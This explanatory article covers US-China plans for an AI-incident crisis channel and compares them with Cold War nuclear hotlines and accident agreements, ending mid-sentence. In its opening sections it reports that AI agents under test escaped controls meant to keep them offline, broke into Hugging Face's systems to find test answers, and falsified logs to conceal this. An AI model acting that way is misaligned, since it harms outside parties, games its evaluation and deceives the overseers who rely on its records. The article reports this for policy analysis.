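# Crisis communication channels between governments during AI incidents

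## What is a crisis channel, and what is an AI incident?

A crisis channel is an agreed way for governments to reach each other quickly in an emergency. People usually call it a hotline when it is direct and used only for emergencies. The United States and the Soviet Union opened the most famous one in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, to lower the risk of accidental nuclear war. Governments later set up similar lines for cyberattacks. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI). Either government could use it to warn, question or reassure the other when an AI system causes, or seems to cause, serious harm across a border.

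Much of the discussion of such a channel goes back to an event in July 2026. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its AI models could attack computer systems. The models worked as agents, meaning they carried out long tasks without a person directing each step, and OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around those controls and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. OpenAI found no malicious intent, Fortune (2026) reported, and a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical review largely agreed.

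Hugging Face knew none of this at first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous agent had carried out from start to finish. The company did not know which model was behind it and had informed the police. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, its investigators connected the two events on 20 July, and the company announced its part the next day. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison reconstructed the sequence from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. He wrote that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

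Both companies are based in the United States, and contact between them was enough to clear the matter up. Suppose instead that the agents had looked for their answers on the servers of a Chinese power company. Chinese engineers would have seen a fast, persistent intrusion, and any trail they found would have led to America. If Beijing had asked Washington about it on 17 July, American officials would have had nothing to report, because OpenAI itself had not yet made the connection, and Beijing could not have told their honest denial from a false one. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, whose article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* features in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua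 University in Beijing cites the Hugging Face incident as a reason sustained communication between the two countries now matters more.

In one cross-border incident, Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to the American state broadcaster Voice of America. As a US ally, Australia had little reason to suspect an American attack, but China would have more reason to in the same position.

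### What "hotline" can mean

Press reports use the term "crisis channel" for arrangements that work quite differently. A leaders' hotline connects heads of government or their closest staff on the rare occasions when one of them may be about to use force. A military line connects defence ministries or commanders, who need to sort out encounters between ships, aircraft and troops. A duty to notify is a rule that obliges a government to send a notification, a message telling another government that an incident has happened or is under way, whenever a trigger, a condition agreed beforehand, occurs. A government can fulfil this duty through an ordinary embassy, and having a dedicated line doesn't by itself create a duty to use it. A regular dialogue is a series of meetings in calm periods, where officials compare their views of the risks and get to know the people they may one day have to call.

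The September 2026 agreement lists a dialogue and a channel as separate items, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The White House called them the "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel". "Super intelligence" has been the Trump administration's official name for AI since that month. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes as a separate item. By November, *The Straits Times* was carrying a report by the news agency AFP that the two presidents would try to bring an "AI crisis hotline" closer at their next summit, though the governments had scheduled the next round of the dialogue for that month. By mid-November, neither government had publicly named a trigger for the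 channel or a point of contact (the office or official who sends and receives the messages), so outsiders could not tell whether the channel would reach the leaders.

Regular dialogue and a crisis channel support each other. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing forum on AI risks that would draw on the experience of the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some use in attending. They argue for starting in September 2026 because officials should develop channels before a crisis forces them to.

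All of these arrangements are confidence-building measures, meaning steps that lower the risk of misunderstanding between rivals without limiting their capabilities. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, called for shared measures of this sort in *U.S. and China Can Show World Leadership by Safeguarding Military AI* (2023), after a Chinese balloon flew over the United States and well before any AI agent had carried out a break-in. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that a dialogue on AI could serve the same purpose, VOA reported, though he thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that U.S.-China relations allow.

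Arms control goes further, limiting the weapons that states may own, test or use. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another Washington research institute, told AFP that a treaty of that kind for AI was "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. A safety regime would have a broader scope still, with binding international rules on how anyone develops or uses AI, military or not, and some means of checking that states comply. This checking, called verification, is how one state establishes that another has made a true statement or kept its promise.

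In November 2026, after the summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The pledge goes beyond a confidence-building measure because it restricts conduct, but without a text or any verification it is still far from arms control.

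### Which events count

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or threatens serious harm, through accident, unauthorised action or deliberate misuse. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which harms are serious. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) explains that the monitor lists the July break-in because an autonomous agent directly harmed property and an organisation's assets. That standard is reasonable for a catalogue, but a line between two governments would need a stricter one, or it would be in constant use. The investor Stephen Wu asked AFP's reporters whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and by mid-November nobody had answered him in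 public.

Speaking to VOA, Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separated accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The division depends on whether anybody intended the harm, which is what a frightened government most wants to know. But it is a little too coarse for deciding what a message should contain, because it groups systems that malfunction with systems that work very well at something their operators had forbidden, and criminal gangs with foreign armies. Taken literally, "during AI research" would also exclude failures of systems already in everyday use.

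The July break-in is an example of an unauthorised action. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* describes the agents as rogue only in the sense that they did something the people in charge of them did not want. An example of a state attack is the operation that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in autumn 2025. According to an opinion article carried by ArcaMax, Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group and reported that AI agents had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work independently. An accident might be an unintended AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, a scenario Chan described to VOA.

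| Cause | Example | What the government at the source could truthfully tell the victim's government |
|---|---|---|
| Accident: a system fails while doing permitted work | A faulty AI security tool shuts down a foreign hospital | It was a fault, and this is how to contain it |
| Unauthorised action: a system pursues its task by forbidden means | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Nobody ordered this, and the developer has stopped it |
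| Deliberate misuse by a third party | A criminal group uses a model to attack a bank | The state had no part in it, and police are looking for the group |
| Deliberate attack by a state | The espionage operation that Anthropic reported | Nothing that would reassure; a denial would be a lie |

A channel can help most with the causes in the upper three rows, where the government at the source can send a message that is both true and calming. That may be why the preparatory talks began there. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports that Bessent said before the September summit that the two sides had discussed a formal mechanism for communicating about risks, including uncontrolled behaviour by AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. Neither government has to accuse the other in order to discuss these two risks.

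The message should contain different information depending on the cause of the incident, and how far up it has to go depends on who is harmed. The victim may be a company, a public service such as a hospital, the armed forces, or a third country outside the channel, as Australia would have been. Sisson told VOA that both leaders should quickly hear of any incident affecting nuclear command-and-control systems or infrastructure of similar importance. The experts disagree about the threshold for less serious incidents. Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's, since the intruders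 obtained limited data and the company found no tampering with its public models.

### From incident to escalation

Escalation is a series of responses in which each side acts more forcefully than before. An AI incident could cause escalation in four steps.

1. The victim detects that something is wrong. At Hugging Face an automated monitoring system picked up the signals.
2. Investigators guess who did it and whether they meant to. Hugging Face's staff could tell that an agent was at work, and they considered two explanations: somebody had disabled the safeguards of a commercial model, or somebody was using a freely downloadable model that had none.
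3. Pressure to respond builds up. A company wants to close the hole. A government also has a public to answer to and armed forces that have to allow for a second blow, so that waiting begins to look dangerous.
4. The victim responds. Hugging Face changed its credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and went to the police. A government might impose sanctions, break into the other side's networks or put forces on alert. The other side then detects that response, makes a guess of its own about what it means, and the sequence starts again.

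Misattribution, which means blaming the wrong actor or mistaking an accident for a deliberate act, occurs at the second step. Hugging Face's experience is a mild example. Its staff considered two explanations, both involving a human attacker, but the main culprit was an unreleased research model in a company's own test programme. Nobody suffered for the mistake because Hugging Face accused no one, but a defence ministry might find it harder to leave the question open.

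A message mainly affects the victim's guess about whether the harm was an accident or an attack. It can give the victim reason to think an apparent attack was an accident, which reduces the pressure to respond. It cannot undo the harm, and once a response is under way it can only influence the next round. If the source notices the problem first, a message can also help the victim detect it sooner. In July the victim, Hugging Face, noticed first and published its notice three days before OpenAI's alarm went off. In a case like that, the useful first message is a question from the victim, which a channel built only for warnings would not carry. Even if the victim could ask, it might not believe the answer.

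A Brookings analysis divides a crisis involving AI-powered military systems into four phases. Retaliation adds a hazard to the military version of the sequence. If governments retaliate with their own AI-enabled platforms, those platforms may also fail or provoke the other side further, and the crisis can spiral out of control. It is hard to judge how likely any of this is. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start a war, or escalate or prolong a conflict, are still lacking. The July case gives good evidence about detection and guessing, but almost none about how governments would behave under pressure.

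Most of this sequence would also fit an ordinary cyberattack. One difference with AI is speed. The agents at Hugging Face left a log of more than 17,000 events, and the company's staff used their own AI tools to reconstruct what happened in hours rather than the usual days. A ministry without such tools would take longer to work out what had happened, while the intrusion went on. AI may also speed up responses. Liao said that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries, and he worried that commanders under wartime pressure would come to rely on its recommendations.

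An AI system's actions can also look intentional when no person intended them. Investigators normally assume that a careful plan was made by a person and that an intruder who covers his tracks knows he is doing wrong. In July, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites, nearly 700 AI agents took part in the break-in and tried to conceal it by falsifying logs. OpenAI describes such conduct as "dangerous actions that no human directed". An analyst who found those logs on a Chinese server would have had good reason to conclude that a hostile organisation was responsible.

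Private developers hold the facts about an AI incident. States own their nuclear weapons and generally know when one has gone astray, but OpenAI owned the models in July, and only its engineers could explain what the agents had been doing and why. Triolo therefore thinks both governments would need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for notifying each other. With no such rule in place, an American official with a working line to Beijing might have had to wait for OpenAI's announcement of 21 July.

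## What have the United States and China agreed?

On 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in, news reports said that the United States and China planned to hold talks on AI in September. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), citing Reuters, traces the plan to a meeting between Trump and Xi in May. The talks therefore did not begin as a response to the break-in, although the idea of a channel for incidents may have. An earlier attempt at talks, under President Biden, had produced few lasting results.

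### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a senior director from the National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American side. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side.

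In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before the September 2026 talks, Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. It covered only that decision and gave neither government a contact for AI incidents.

The Geneva talks and the State Department post both ended with the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society attributes this mainly to how the American government had staffed the channel. The arrangement that replaced it in 2026 is run by more senior people, but it also depends heavily on who they are.

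Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation and agreed to start talks between their governments when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Washington Examiner reported two months later. This got less attention than chips, the subject of much of the public debate about AI before the trip. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 17 May, presents the visit's results mainly as deals for American workers, farmers and industry. It also records that the two presidents wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and that Xi would come to Washington in the autumn.

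### The New York talks

*US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported at the start of September, citing sources, that Bessent would lead the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. But when Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York, he told reporters afterwards that the talks had focused on both trade and AI (Reuters, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Xinhua, 2026), from China's state news agency, also places the exchange within consultations on "economic and trade issues".

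Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent concentrated on getting an incident channel. According to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, he said future discussions could cover protocols for responding to AI agents that nobody can control, and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Such a protocol would set out what each side does after receiving a warning, but nobody has published one.

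China's Ministry of Commerce gave the fullest official account of how the talks are related on 28 September. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the ministry said the two teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. They agreed that He and Bessent would set up an AI dialogue under the existing mechanism for economic and trade consultations. The ministry added that the dialogue had already held its first session, which would make the November meeting the second, although Yeni Şafak described it as the first.

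One advantage of putting AI under the trade mechanism is that a vice premier and a cabinet secretary already meet regularly and can get a decision from their presidents much faster than the officials who met in Geneva could. But neither of them runs the agencies that would investigate a cyberattack or put forces on alert, so an urgent message sent through their offices would still have to be passed on to those agencies.

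The AI talks may also suffer if the trade talks go badly, because the same two men lead both. The two countries extended their trade truce by only two months beyond its expiry on 10 November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, so a serious quarrel over tariffs could come in January. Neither government has said that the AI dialogue depends on the truce.

### The September texts

Xi's state visit ended on Friday 25 September. The White House released a fact sheet late that night, and China's State Council published its own text the next day. AI was one subject among many. The Chinese side counted eight points of consensus, Mint reports. The American results also included coal sales, lower tariffs on goods worth $30 billion in each direction and two pandas for an American zoo, according to AFP. The passage on AI appears to be three sentences long in each text, judging by the quotations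 in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| | White House, 25 September | State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The countries "established" the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides agreed on "the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
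| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | They agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | They agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The passages match so closely that the negotiators probably agreed on the wording, except for the name of the technology. Beijing said only that it respected the American choice of name. The difference between "by" and "in" November seems unimportant, since the Ministry of Commerce later referred to a meeting before the end of the month.

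The American text describes the dialogue as already existing, but both texts describe the channel as something the governments have agreed to create. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας* (2026) points out that neither side gave a date for the channel to start working. These texts therefore don't support the claim that the United States and China "have" an AI hotline.

The quoted passages do not contain the word "serious", so they set no minimum level of harm. They don't use the word "hotline" either, though Berkowitz notes that some people have likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Neither passage obliges anyone to send a message, so Washington would not break any promise in them if it kept quiet after an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company.

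The agreement also leaves both countries free to build what they like. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", Khaleej Times reported.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, but cites analysts who thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. According to Yeni Şafak, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone, and repeated that the United Nations should have the central role in governing the technology.

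### What Bessent added in November

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This goes further than the September texts. "Direct" suggests that the channel would bypass the usual diplomatic route, "alerting" that the country where the trouble starts should speak first, and "serious" that incidents would have to meet a threshold of severity.

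Those words are weak evidence of what was agreed, because they are a journalist's paraphrase of one American official, Bessent, and there is no matching Chinese statement. They may reflect details that the negotiators had settled in private since September, or Bessent may equally have been describing the same three sentences more vividly.

He was more explicit about the dialogue, which he said was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. Some outlets, including Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), reported the speech as the dialogue's launch, but the Chinese ministry had announced the first session six weeks earlier.

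Bessent also said that the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. But on 16 November, days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

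### Shenzhen and the question of human control

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The two governments have described their discussion of AI quite differently.

In the Chinese version, Xi told Trump that the two countries should cooperate to prevent the security risks of AI and keep the technology "under human control", according to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

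Bessent gave the American version a day later, in a CNBC television interview. The unwritten pledge on military AI comes from that interview, and his wording of it varied. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

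Armed forces use AI to pick out objects in drone footage and to rank possible threats. Under the first formula, a person would have to take part in every decision that followed, while the other two would presumably allow a system to carry out a small strike by itself. According to Centrum.cz, it is also unclear whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each attack. TechRadar notes that the word "major" is unclear too, as the governments have yet to define it.

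Bessent's account and Xinhua's are compatible, since a general wish to keep AI under human control would include military AI. Xi may well have said what Bessent reported. But only the American side has described the pledge in military terms, which makes it hard for Washington to hold Beijing to it. If Beijing confirms the military pledge, it will extend the 2024 understanding from nuclear weapons to military operations in general.

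Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. The article, first published by The Epoch Times, lists no guardrails beyond the one Bessent had described, so the remark is not good evidence of a wider agreement.

Frudd also quotes Bessent as saying in the CNBC interview that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models". But the best-known AI break-in of the year came from an American company's models. Bessent leads a dialogue meant to prevent misunderstandings, and he would do better to leave the question of blame open, at least in public.

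Reuters' report of the interview, carried by The Straits Times, mentions no progress on the channel. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Abiri's opinion article in the Chinese magazine *Caixin*, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the channel as something the two countries had agreed to establish in September. He called it a good first step and pointed out that a notification arrives only after something has gone wrong. He wanted the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

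### The second session and the G20

The Taiwanese newspaper *United Daily News* reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the next session of the dialogue. The two teams had been discussing the agenda, topics and participants, partly in person and partly online.

At the end of November, no report that the session had taken place, and no statement of its results, could be found in English or Chinese. Officials may have met quietly, or the date, which only one newspaper reported, may be wrong. But Xinhua had published an account of the September exchange within a day of the New York meeting, so the lack of reports is at least weak evidence that the second session was delayed or produced nothing that either side wanted to announce.

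Expectations had been low. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Other experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought a first exchange of information about recent incidents and safety practices would be enough to show that both governments were serious.

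The presidents' next chance to discuss the matter is the summit of the G20, a group of large economies, in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to aif.ru's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The summit would be their fourth meeting of the year. No agenda item on AI or the channel was publicly known at the time of that interview, about two weeks before the summit.

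### What is public and what is not

At the end of November 2026, the public knew that a dialogue existed, that He and Bessent led it under the trade mechanism, and that it had met at least once. The public also knew that both governments had promised a channel between them for AI incidents. The following terms were still missing from the public record:

- Start date: neither government had said when the channel would open, or whether it already had.
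- Triggers: the September passages do not define an "incident". Bessent's reported reference to serious ones is the only hint of a threshold, and nobody has said who would judge whether an event meets it.
- Obligation: it is unknown whether a government must send an alert when a trigger occurs or may decide each time.
- Staff: the leaders of the dialogue have names, but the office that would send or receive an alert does not. Triolo told VOA that the job would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies.
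- Content: neither side has said what an alert would contain, for example whether it would name the company or the model involved.
- Response times: there is no published deadline for sending an alert, for acknowledging one or for answering a question.
- Confidentiality: no published rule covers what the receiving government may do with the information, such as passing it to its intelligence services or making it public. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.
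- What follows an alert: the texts contain nothing about further questions, technical help, a joint investigation or a promise to hold back from retaliation while the facts are still coming in.

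## How did the nuclear hotlines work, and did they help?

The United States and the Soviet Union had to settle most of these terms for nuclear weapons. This took them from 1963 to 1987, and they began with the simplest part, a line between the two leaders.

### The slow letters of 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had no direct line, so they wrote to each other through ordinary diplomatic channels. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes these exchanges as sluggish and sometimes confused, with delays of many hours. Khrushchev's first long offer of a settlement is usually said to have taken nearly twelve hours to receive and decode. At one point Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to make decisions by guessing at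 Moscow's intentions.

Proposals for a direct link failed in 1958. The United States tried again on 12 December 1962, arguing in a paper for an eighteen-nation disarmament committee that a government that misreads an accident may respond too quickly and too forcefully. The same reasoning would apply to an AI incident. To Washington's surprise, the Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963. Negotiators signed a memorandum in Geneva on 20 June, and the line opened on 30 August.

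### How the 1963 line worked

The hotline carried text, and the red telephone seen in films never existed. Each government wrote in its own language, and the other translated. Under the terms in the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link*, the two sides exchanged four sets of teleprinters, machines that type out incoming messages, so that each could print the other's alphabet. According to a press caption from August 1963, reproduced by the Crypto Museum, both languages were used to protect against translation errors. Text also leaves an exact record and lets a leader consult advisers before answering. The economist Thomas Schelling, one of the hotline's early advocates, worried about "the mischievous influence of haste", and writing messages slows people down a little.

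The main circuit ran by cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. Aerospace Corporation (2021) also lists a backup radio circuit through Tangier, Morocco. Encoding machines at both ends scrambled the text using matching tapes. Each government prepared the tapes for its own messages and delivered them to the other's embassy, which sent them on to its capital. The hotline therefore required the two rivals to cooperate on routine logistics even when there was no crisis.

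The memorandum requires each government to keep the link working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but it doesn't require either government to send any. It reserves the link for emergencies. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hotline*, the Americans reasoned that using the link for everyday business would make it less effective.

According to Electrospaces (2012), a blog on communications security, Washington's first test message was the sentence about the quick brown fox and the lazy dog, which uses every letter of the alphabet, followed by the numerals. Moscow replied with a poetic description of the city's setting sun. Until June 1967, the leaders used the line only to exchange New Year greetings, according to The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*.

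The two governments have since upgraded the link three times. In 1971 they agreed to add satellite links, which began working in January 1978. The Federation of American Scientists' *Annex to the Agreement on Measures to Improve the Direct Communications Link* shows that they kept the old circuits running in the meantime to avoid a gap in service. In 1984 they agreed to add fax machines, which were faster and could carry maps and drawings, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link*. They added email on 1 January 2008.

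Miller cites the strategist Desmond Ball, who concluded in 1991 that the hotline still could not keep the two capitals connected throughout a nuclear exchange.

### What the leaders used it for

The hotline's first real test came on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The United States backed Israel, and the Soviet Union backed Egypt and Syria. An aide woke President Johnson with the news at 4.30 a.m., and about an hour later the secretary of state sent his Soviet counterpart a message outside the hotline. Premier Alexei Kosygin's hotline message arrived at 7.59, according to the U.S. State Department's *217. Editorial Note*. The LBJ Library's *Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ, 6/5/67, 7.47 AM* records that Moscow sent it at 7.47 and that Johnson replied at 8.57.

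An answer in 70 minutes was much faster than in 1962. Most of that time went on translating, thinking and drafting, which better cables would not have shortened. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, a reprint of American documents, shows a gap of 40 minutes on 8 June between one of Kosygin's messages and a first rough translation. The line had carried greetings for four years, but senior officials evidently learned only on the first day that its American end was in the Pentagon. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, then had it extended to the White House.

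Johnson and Kosygin exchanged twenty messages by 10 June. In many of his, Johnson tried to assure Kosygin that the United States was also trying to restrain Israel and wanted a ceasefire. His message of 8 June came very close to the use the designers had in mind. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, he told Kosygin that American aircraft were heading for the area to investigate. Without that explanation, Soviet officers who saw the aircraft might have thought that the United States was joining the war.

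Two days later, Kosygin used the line to make a threat. Israeli troops were still advancing in Syria, and he complained that Johnson's information about a halt to the fighting "is not borne out". Unless the war stopped within hours, he wrote, Soviet action might lead to a clash and "a grave catastrophe". Johnson decided he had to look tough and ordered the US 6th Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. Miller concludes that the hotline intensified the crisis at that moment.

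Historians disagree about what the Soviet hotline threat achieved. Israel completed its capture of the Golan Heights that same day and was ready to stop, which Miller regards as at least part of the reason the crisis passed. An article at the History News Network makes the contested argument that the Soviet Union had planned to intervene and that its threat halted the Israeli advance. The threat and the Israeli success came within hours of each other, so timing alone cannot show whether the threat made Israel stop.

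The hotline exchange during the 1967 war was also rather different from what the Americans had planned for. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) finds that Moscow started most of the exchanges. It used the hotline broadly because it attached no special diplomatic significance to it. Washington could take a message as a sign of extreme danger when Moscow only wanted a quick way to write. Simon and Simon judge the hotline a poor channel for negotiating, partly because ordinary diplomacy could not keep up with it. In 1967 the leaders failed to take account of an important meeting between their diplomats because reports of it travelled more slowly than the hotline messages.

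Later uses of the hotline had even less to do with reassurance. During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, helped draft a hotline message "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. President Carter claimed to have used the line for the toughest message of his presidency, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

A more famous threat came during the Middle East war, on 24 October 1973, when the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev warned Nixon that the Soviet Union might intervene on its own to enforce a ceasefire, and the United States put its forces on a higher alert worldwide. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes the confrontation as a near collision between the superpowers. By most accounts the Soviet ambassador read the warning to Kissinger over an ordinary telephone, though some treat it as another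 threat sent over the hotline. Miller does not include it among his examples of the line's use.

### The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents

The 1963 memorandum created a line without specifying what should go through it. The two governments partly filled that gap on 30 September 1971 with an agreement on nuclear accidents, and on the same day they agreed to add satellites to the line. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* explains that both agreements came from special working groups at the talks on limiting strategic weapons. The accidents agreement is the closest nuclear parallel to the channel that the United States and China have promised each other, and is short enough to set out in a table.

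| Article | When it applies | What the governments promised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At all times | Each maintains its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons, and improves them as it thinks necessary |
| 2 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war | Each notifies the other immediately, and the weapon's owner tries to make it harmless or destroy it |
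| 3 | Missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or there are signs of interference with those systems or related communications, and this could create a risk of nuclear war | Each notifies the other immediately |
| 4 | A planned missile launch will go beyond the launching country's territory towards the other | The launching country gives notice in advance |
| 5 | Some other unexplained nuclear incident occurs | Each acts so as to reduce the chance of misinterpretation, and may send or request information |
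| 6 | A government has something to send or ask | Urgent messages go mainly over the hotline, and others by any means |
| 7 | By mutual agreement | The two consult on how the agreement is working and on possible amendments |

The most valuable word in Article 2 is "unexplained", because it means a government must report an incident before its investigators have finished. If it waited for them, the other side might already have drawn its own conclusions. The first message can simply be that something has happened and the government does not yet know why.

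Article 2 assumes, though, that the government at the source knows something has gone wrong, which was not true at first in the Hugging Face break-in. Article 3 may therefore be the better model for AI, because it places the duty to report on the government that notices something strange, whoever caused it. Under a similar rule, Beijing would immediately report an unexplained intrusion at a Chinese power company and ask Washington about it, without first deciding whether Americans were responsible. Washington could then ask its AI developers to check their own systems. Beijing would have to accept revealing how quickly it can detect an intruder.

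The agreement lets each government judge for itself whether an incident "could create a risk" of war, so a government can keep an embarrassing accident quiet by deciding that the risk was small. Article 5 allows a government to ask for information, but the text does not oblige the other to answer. It also provides no way to check what a notice claims. The agreement is a useful model for drafting, but it is poor evidence of how a duty to notify would work, because Miller describes no hotline message that gave notice of an accident under Article 2.

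### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

Advance notice of missile launches, under Article 4, was easier to turn into a routine. But a line between leaders is poorly suited to routine notices, and three scares in the autumn of 1983 strengthened the case for something more permanent. Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner. Weeks later, a Soviet early warning system falsely reported five American missiles, and a single colonel decided not to raise the alarm. In November, Soviet officials misread a NATO exercise as possible preparation for a real attack.

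Two American senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, led a group that wanted centres in both countries to watch for dangerous events around the clock. Staff there would also exchange views on nuclear doctrine and stay in close contact if terrorists got hold of a nuclear weapon. The governments settled for much less. Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite CIA reports that the American delegation had proposed various roles for the centres, but the Soviet side insisted on limiting them to nuclear matters. Some American commentators instead suspected the Reagan administration of shrinking the plan to limit Congress's influence over the negotiations.

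The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement in September 1987 to set up nuclear risk reduction centres, which opened on 1 April 1988. According to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, the American centre is in the State Department and the Soviet, now Russian, one is in the Ministry of Defence. The centres mainly exchange the notices that arms control treaties and similar agreements require. They have no role in managing crises, and the hotline remains reserved for heads of government.

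Several questions that the US–China texts leave open take up only a few lines in the 1987 agreement:

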